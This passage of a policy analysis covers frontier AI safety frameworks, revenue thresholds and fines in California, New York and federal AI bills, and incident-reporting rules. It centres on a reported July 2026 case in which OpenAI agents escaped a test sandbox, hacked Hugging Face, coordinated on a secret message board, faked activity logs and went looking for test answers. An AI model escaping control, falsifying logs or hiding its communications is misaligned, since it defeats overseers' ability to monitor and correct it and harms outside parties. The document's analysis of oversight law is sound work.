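| Anthropic (May 2025) | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | It may adjust recommended security levels if public models with weaker security have similar abilities |
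| Meta (February 2025) | A model is critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon (February 2025) | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools |

These clauses had become broader over time. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. It adopted the broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI's original framework had no such clause. Google DeepMind moved partly the other way in September 2025, when it removed a statement that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

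OpenAI's clause allows changes to the safeguards but not to the capability threshold, so Astra would still be at the Critical level if every competitor had an equally capable model. Meta's clause affects the threshold itself. If two companies each have a model that could guide a terrorist through making the same weapon, then on a literal reading of the clause neither model is critical, because the attack could happen without either one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

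It is reasonable for developers to consider what competitors do. If anyone can already download a dangerous model with no safeguards, strict controls on an equally capable model may prevent few attacks, while still costing money and possibly driving customers to the less careful company. To use its clause, OpenAI must also rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that changing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would also press the US government to regulate the risk.

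Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A developer would have to measure a competitor's model, even though developers struggle to measure their own. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The developer would also have to know how good the competitor's safeguards are, although companies keep some of them secret. An error in either comparison could lead the developer to lower its own safeguards without good reason.

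Even a correct comparison with another model may not show that weaker safeguards are harmless. A criminal may not know that the other model exists, or may find it hard to use. An attacker can also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone. The added harm is clearer for accidents, because their number grows with the number of users. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that removes its own safeguards exposes its customers to the same danger. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

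The clauses could lower standards across the industry in two ways. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, several competitors could relax their safeguards at once, so that the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. Standards could also decline gradually. If six companies act in turn and each accepts a 5% increase over the level of risk it finds, the total risk rises by 34%.

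OpenAI's promise to remain more careful than its competitor reduces the first danger but does not remove it, because the minimum level of care it promises still falls when the competitor becomes less careful. Other industries rarely allow this. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

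The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers compare their security with that of openly available models. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether developers may use the same comparison to justify weaker safeguards against a model's dangerous behavior or misuse.

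## Revenue thresholds in American frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois classify a company as a frontier developer if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety plan, summarize their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

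Illinois was the last of the three to act, with SB 315 in 2026. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What each group of developers must do

California's SB 53 divides the duties as follows:

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
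|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a new model on release, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
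| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Every frontier developer must report incidents (first row), but SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to do so (last row). The state might still find out, because the law protects safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general.

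A smaller developer that keeps its model in-house also has to disclose very little. It must publish a basic report only when it makes the model available to others, and it doesn't have to send summaries of internal risks to the state. It may never report anything to California unless it has a critical safety incident.

The revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that have the same controlling owner. Modest chatbot sales would not exempt xAI from the heavier duties, because SpaceX owns it and SpaceX's revenue counts too. A minority investor's revenue does not count, even if the investor has put billions of dollars into the developer.

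New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same two thresholds as California's law and nearly the same division of duties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a statement naming their main owners with a new state office every two years, and help pay for the office. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers accept that they are covered and ask about any that are missing. Unlike California, New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

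### How the thresholds changed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

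SB 53 originally had no revenue test, and as late as July 8, 2025, it applied to any company that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a second condition, annual revenue of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the figure had risen to $500 million, which the committee's analysis that month lists among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

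The higher figure was a concession to industry, but the September version also brought more companies under the incident reporting rule. In July, all the duties fell on "large developers", so a company with little revenue would have had none. The September version created the lower tier:

| Revenue of a developer above 10^26 operations | July 2025, after the committee's changes | September 2025 |
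|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | No duties | Basic duties, including incident reports |
| $100 million to $500 million | All duties | Basic duties |
| More than $500 million | All duties | All duties |

According to the committee, the two tiers apply the stricter transparency duties to companies with the resources to meet them, while holding every frontier developer to a minimum set of rules. This is a reasonable way to divide paperwork, but it is harder to justify for risks from internal use, which depend on the model and who has access to it, not on the developer's revenue.

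The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. It relied instead on yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which cannot change the definition itself. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had advised lawmakers to make sure that someone could update the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measures.

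The attorney general's power would have had limits too. If developers that were less well resourced or far behind the frontier turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only have proposed a solution to the legislature. But a company can be well resourced without earning much, so the attorney general could probably have covered a startup with billions of dollars from investors. The department can still recommend covering such a startup, because SB 53 tells it to aim the definition at "well-resourced frontier developers".

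New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, even if they had little revenue. The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster describe the purpose as closer alignment with California, which could make it easier for developers to comply in both states. But a company that has spent $300 million on training and sold nothing no longer counts as a large developer, as it would have under the original test.

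### Powerful models without much revenue

A company doesn't need large sales to train a frontier model. The 25,000-chip cluster described in the discussion of compute thresholds would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days, or 69 million chip-hours. If the company rented the chips at $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $139 million. Failed runs, experiments and salaries would add to the cost, but investors have given far more than this to AI startups that didn't yet have a product to sell.

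Suppose a lab with $20 million in revenue raises $2 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. In California, it must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or tell the state how it protects the model's weights. A competitor with an identical model and $600 million in revenue must do both.

No developer with public figures for both compute and revenue clearly fits this description today. The three models with public estimates above 10^26 come from xAI and Anthropic, and both companies are far above the revenue threshold once affiliates are counted. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on a federal draft with similar tiers, concludes that nearly every developer is either "large" or not covered. That may be true of companies whose models are on sale, but it is harder to know about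 labs that publish neither their compute nor their accounts, which are the labs most likely to fit the description.

The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $6 billion in 2027 will not be a large frontier developer until January 2028. It could release several generations of models in the meantime. The delay means companies know at the start of each year whether they qualify, but it is longest for the fastest-growing companies.

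### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulation shows what can happen when a company grows quickly beneath a size threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to regulate banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed relaxed many of its requirements for these banks.

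Silicon Valley Bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It was well above the old threshold throughout, but never reached the new one. Even the requirements for banks above $100 billion took effect slowly, and the bank's first Fed stress test was not due until 2024. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

In its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Fed blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that its own examiners had not understood how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and had not acted forcefully enough on those they found. It concluded that the way it carried out the 2018 law, together with a change in its approach to supervision, had lowered standards, made the rules more complex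 and encouraged examiners to be less assertive.

The review estimated that under the older liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have been a clear warning. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, accepted that tougher requirements might not have saved the bank, but thought they would probably have made it more resilient. So the case doesn't prove that the higher threshold caused the failure. Examiners already knew about some of the bank's weaknesses, and better rules would not have helped much if examiners had still been slow to act.

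The gap in the AI laws may be harder to close than the one in banking. A bank's assets roughly measure the damage its failure could do, so a growing bank will eventually cross the threshold. Revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, so a lab that never sells its model can stay below $500 million indefinitely while the model becomes more dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank also had examiners throughout its growth, whereas a small frontier developer has none.

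### Regulating companies by what they spend

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate whole companies rather than particular models or uses, and choose which companies to cover by their spending on AI research and development or on compute. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a rule would cover.

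They first point to weaknesses in compute thresholds for single models. Developers now improve models in ways that a count of training operations misses, and many of the dangers depend on how a company guards its weights, what it lets its models do internally, and whether it acts on warnings. A company-wide rule covers all of this without anyone having to decide which models crossed a threshold.

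A spending threshold of, say, $1 billion a year would also cover the lab with $2 billion and no customers. A developer usually has to spend heavily before it has a frontier model, and it has the model before it has the revenue, so a spending test would bring it under the law at the earliest stage. The developer could also tell from its budget whether the law would apply. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is to favor tests that developers can apply before they start training.

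The department must also favor simple tests that outsiders can check, and spending is complicated to measure and hard to check. Private companies don't publish their research budgets. An investor may supply some of a company's compute in exchange for shares, at a price the two of them choose. If the company also makes cars or phones, accountants would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary counts as AI research. Revenue has some of these problems at private companies, but tax authorities and auditors already measure it, and what counts as revenue is less disputable.

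Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to the proposal. A small company could build something dangerous for a few million dollars by training a model on a larger model's answers. A spending threshold would not cover that company, and neither would thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of harmless companies. This is a good reason to let regulators add particular companies below the threshold, as the European Commission can do with models, but a weak reason to prefer revenue to spending.

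A spending test could also cover companies that spend heavily on less dangerous AI, such as software for self-driving cars. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the compute test for all frontier developers and using spending only to decide which of them have the heavier duties. A simple version would treat a frontier developer as large if it exceeded either $500 million in revenue or a set amount of spending. This would include developers that spend heavily on research but sell nothing, as well as high-revenue developers that hide their research costs.

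California has an early chance to consider which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, counts this among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### The bills in Congress

A draft federal bill included a revenue test that would have exempted more developers than the states' tests do. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft in June 2026, and it would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's main definitions followed the state laws but added a revenue requirement for ordinary frontier developers. A company would have needed $50 million in annual revenue to be covered at all, and $500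 million to count as large.

The lab with revenue of $20 million would therefore have had no duties under the frontier provisions, not even to report an incident. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls the two tiers fairly prudent because they give the government some view of smaller developers before they are large enough for full audits. The $50 million requirement mainly helps developers that have trained a very large model and have little to sell, because the compute test already excludes nearly all the startups with modest products and small staffs for which the requirement makes sense.

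In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the part of the draft on frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's requirements also vary with a developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

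By December there were three main proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act:

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
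| MONITOR | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

A coverage test matters more in these bills than in the state laws, because it would also determine which labs must have their models checked. Leaving a lab out of a state law reduces the information the state gets, while leaving it out of a licensing law would let it release a dangerous model without anyone's approval.

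The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. This would reach models with no customers, but only if the bill's coverage doesn't depend on revenue. The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, and let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

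None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the states' $500 million threshold would probably still matter if one of them passed.

### Fixed fines and fines that grow with revenue

The fines under these laws give the largest developers little incentive to comply. California's legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation when it raised the revenue threshold. New York's amendment reduced its fines by the same proportion, according to Morrison Foerster, to a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

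The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to developers with turnover below €500 million, and the 3% cap applies above that.

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.1 billion, from the figures it gave investors. The table uses that amount as if it were a full year's turnover, and compares it with an invented developer that has revenue of $1 billion:

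| Rule | Developer with $1 billion | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $3 million |
| EU AI Act | $30 million | $993 million |

Anthropic's maximum fine in Europe would be higher, since a fine in 2027 would be based on its revenue for all of 2026. In the third quarter, the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

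A reporting threshold that rises with revenue lets larger companies leave larger events unreported, while a fine that rises with revenue increases their penalty for failing to report. A "whichever is higher" formula would likewise give every company the more lenient of two thresholds in a reporting rule, but in a fine it gives every company the harsher of two maximums.

Suppose a company cares only about money, and reporting an incident would cost it D in lost business. If the maximum fine for hiding the incident is F and the chance that the authorities find out is p, the company does better by staying silent whenever D is greater than p × F. With a 25% chance of discovery, California's fine deters the company only if the report would cost it less than $250,000. For a company of Anthropic's size, the European maximum would raise that figure to about $248 million.

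Real companies have other reasons to report, since a cover-up can lead to lawsuits and drive away customers and staff. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine, and California's law ties the amount to the severity of the violation. Even so, a company would have to commit 993 violations, each fined at the California maximum, to match one maximum European fine.

Revenue is an imperfect basis for a fine. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so its maximum fine could be very large compared with the business in which the violation occurred. The lab with $2 billion in the bank and $20 million in revenue faces a European maximum of €15 million, less than 1% of its money. SB 1047 would have capped penalties for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety at 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a training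 run costing $139 million, the caps would have been $13.9 million and $41.7 million. A penalty based on spending could apply to a company with no revenue, but in this case it would still be small compared with the lab's funds.

The June 2026 federal draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day, regardless of the company's size. Because the total can grow each day, a developer that has already missed the deadline still has a reason to report promptly.

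## The Hugging Face break-in and California's reporting law

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test. California officials later concluded that the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI was well above the law's coverage thresholds for training compute and revenue, but the break-in did not meet the event threshold, which is the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

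### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Many copies of the models were acting on their own as agents inside isolated test environments. Some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. OpenAI said the models had gone looking for the answers to the test.

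Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. On July 16, Hugging Face published an account describing more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. Several days later, OpenAI announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. It was still unclear whether the agents had taken Hugging Face customers' data.

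OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The groups reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did during those 18 days, but they do not establish what OpenAI knew or when.

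Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators on August 10 that OpenAI's announcement of the incident had led Anthropic to review 141,000 logs from its own tests. The review found the three intrusions that Anthropic had disclosed in July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Other developers can therefore learn from a report even when the incident injured nobody.

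### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Published summaries of SB 53 differ on what a developer must report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* includes a loss of control that causes major property damage, which is not in the statute. KQED describes the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out deception by a model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

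- **Weights:** someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

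A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
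- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The table applies the four definitions to the break-in.

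| Kind of incident | What happened | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No public evidence that anyone took a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | An autonomous cyberattack by models that had evaded control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | The models left their test environment and attacked a company | Death or bodily injury |
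| Deception | Agents faked activity logs | Whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk |

The break-in closely matches the loss-of-control clause, except that the clause requires an injury. OpenAI would have had to report the incident if the agents' actions had broken one person's wrist. But if they had caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, neither this clause nor the one on catastrophic harm would have applied.

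Legislators added some of these requirements late. According to the California State Assembly, the July 2025 bill defined catastrophic risk by more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the number of people to 50 and counted serious injuries as well as deaths. The injury requirements for weights and loss of control probably come from the September amendment, which limited some kinds of incident to actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

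### Did the deception clause apply?

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It does require that a model deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The faked logs seem to meet that requirement, because a developer needs accurate logs to know what its agents are doing.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so on a plain reading the exclusion probably does not apply, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI could argue that a model told to hack will naturally try to hide its tracks.

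It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents hid their communications and attacked a real company without a human directing them, which suggests that more capable models could do far more damage. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to do well on a test and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The law gives no method for deciding between these views.

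California's emergency office, which receives the reports, decided the break-in was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators at the August 10 hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to have AI companies report every cyber incident.

Neither remark deals with the deception clause, and Snow gave his view about two weeks before the investigators published their findings on the faked logs. He was clearly right about the three kinds of incident that require harm, but whether the deception clause applies is debatable, and no court has ruled on it.

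The developer usually makes this judgment first, because the state may not know that anything has happened. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could in principle have filed a report. But the victim of an attack may not know that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

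### The same break-in under other laws

New York's original RAISE Act had a much broader definition. It required a report within 72 hours of a "safety incident", which included several kinds of warning event:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- the theft or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
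- unauthorized use of a model.

These events counted even if nobody had been injured, but only if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under this wording, because its controls had failed and its models had attacked a company without being told to. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in showed an increased risk of critical harm, but its case would have been weaker than under California's law, where the same kind of question arises only if the model has deceived its developer.

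New York then amended the act to follow California. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that New York and Illinois now use essentially the same definition as California, but with a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. The break-in would probably not be reportable in either state, except perhaps as deception. Neither law applied in July, because both take effect at the start of 2027.

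The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report a "serious incident" without undue delay. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

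Fischer and Presta report that the definition arguably would not cover the break-in. The strongest argument that it does is probably based on fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data, but that depends on what the agents took. It is also unclear how the Act treats an unreleased model, though this is less of an obstacle because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI signed, is clearer about cyberattacks. It gives developers 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The European Commission has also indicated in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

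| Rule | Deadline | Was the break-in reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | No, according to the state, though the deception clause is debatable |
| New York, original wording | 72 hours | Probably |
| New York, amended wording | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act alone | Without undue delay | Uncertain |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | Probably |

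OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. This does not prove that OpenAI was required to, because companies can notify a regulator as a precaution. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

The EU also asks for more information than California does. Under the code, a developer must describe the chain of events, the harm and the root cause, send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. A report to California must include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add information later but does not have to.

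### Disclosure without a duty to report

After July, the public learned about further incidents mostly when companies chose to disclose them or journalists found out. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologized. Google took nearly two months to confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

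Anthropic behaved better in October, when it told the US government that a model that was supposed to fill out a practice form had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department processed none of the applications and its systems were never compromised.

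The White House's AI task force then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires such reports. The order also leaves companies to decide what counts as an incident.

### OpenAI's proposal

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called on governments to make AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it.

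OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The definition would work as a precursor trigger because the conduct would not have to succeed. It would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents used stolen credentials and got into a production database.

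The proposal would still leave large gaps. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That episode would probably not count, because the model does not seem to have threatened anyone's confidential information. Deception that stayed inside OpenAI would not count either. If human hackers stole a model's weights, that would also not count, because the definition covers only the model's conduct.

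Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed the request. He thought it was useful for OpenAI to acknowledge that a model can be dangerous before it is released, an idea that policymakers still find novel. He was less impressed by the company's account of its earlier support for SB 53.

### Wiener's criticism

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local in September that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the break-in. This is plausible because SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included autonomous behavior and critical failures of controls, much like New York's original wording, and did not require an injury. But the incident had to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that the break-in qualified.

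Calvin went further and argued that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits that helped prevent such incidents. This claim is harder to judge, because nobody knows what the auditors would have found or whether OpenAI would have acted on it.

Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that his earlier bill was right. In July, he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was not finished. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, did not regret doing so. Khanna thought Congress should regulate the companies instead.

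Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But its annual review addresses only which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of a critical safety incident that excluded the break-in.

### California's lawsuit

A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued the company on November 16.

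The most striking allegation is that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state also alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses;
- ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
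- misled the public about its safeguards and about the incidents;
- obstructed the investigation by refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about.

No court has yet ruled on these claims. The investigators' findings support parts of the state's account, such as the agents' deceptive behavior. But the investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, so their report cannot show whether the company was reckless.

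The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control. It could include anything from an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have visited to an attack on a company. Even so, judging by this figure, publicly known incidents may be a small share of the total.

OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed similar incidents.

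Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, neither of which requires companies to report incidents. The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus a court order and restitution. If a court treated each of 80 episodes as one violation, the penalty for one defendant would be at most $200,000, but counting violations differently could produce a much larger sum.

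A lawsuit like this can reveal information that SB 53 did not. But the state took four months to file it, and the suit depended on Hugging Face and OpenAI publicly disclosing the attack.

### The case for a high threshold

The California expert group whose 2025 report shaped SB 53 warned that "adverse events" are hard to define clearly and that governments may lack the resources to monitor incident reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). A threshold that requires death, injury or enormous damage reduces both problems.

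Legal certainty is probably the best argument for requiring an injury. A company can usually tell whether someone has died, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a model's behavior shows an increased risk of catastrophe. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, so it needs to know what the law requires. This is a reason for a precise definition, but a definition can be precise without requiring an injury. OpenAI's own proposal, for example, is fairly precise and has no injury requirement.

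The workload would depend on how the state defined a single incident. If ten developers each had 80 episodes a year and reported each one, they would file 800 reports, or about three every working day, which a small team of specialists could read. If the state required a report for every agent that misbehaved, the Hugging Face attack alone could produce 700 reports. Developers would also have to search for incidents, as Anthropic did in its 141,000 logs. Searching is expensive, but a company that runs dangerous tests should probably check its logs anyway.

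Confidentiality is a weaker objection in California, because SB 53 already protects the reports. Companies file them through a confidential portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Cal OES may share them with other parts of government, but it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, it will publish only anonymized, aggregated information each year.

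This protection also limits what the public would gain from a lower threshold. If OpenAI had reported the break-in only to the state, Californians might have waited until 2027 for an anonymous summary. State officials could have acted sooner, for example by warning other developers, but the law does not require them to.

Companies may also be less candid if a report can lead to a lawsuit. Bonta's complaint gives them reason to be cautious, because it uses what OpenAI allegedly told his office against the company. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, suggests testing "safe harbors" that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and openly, much as the Superfund law protects people who report spills truthfully.

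### Proposals to change the definition

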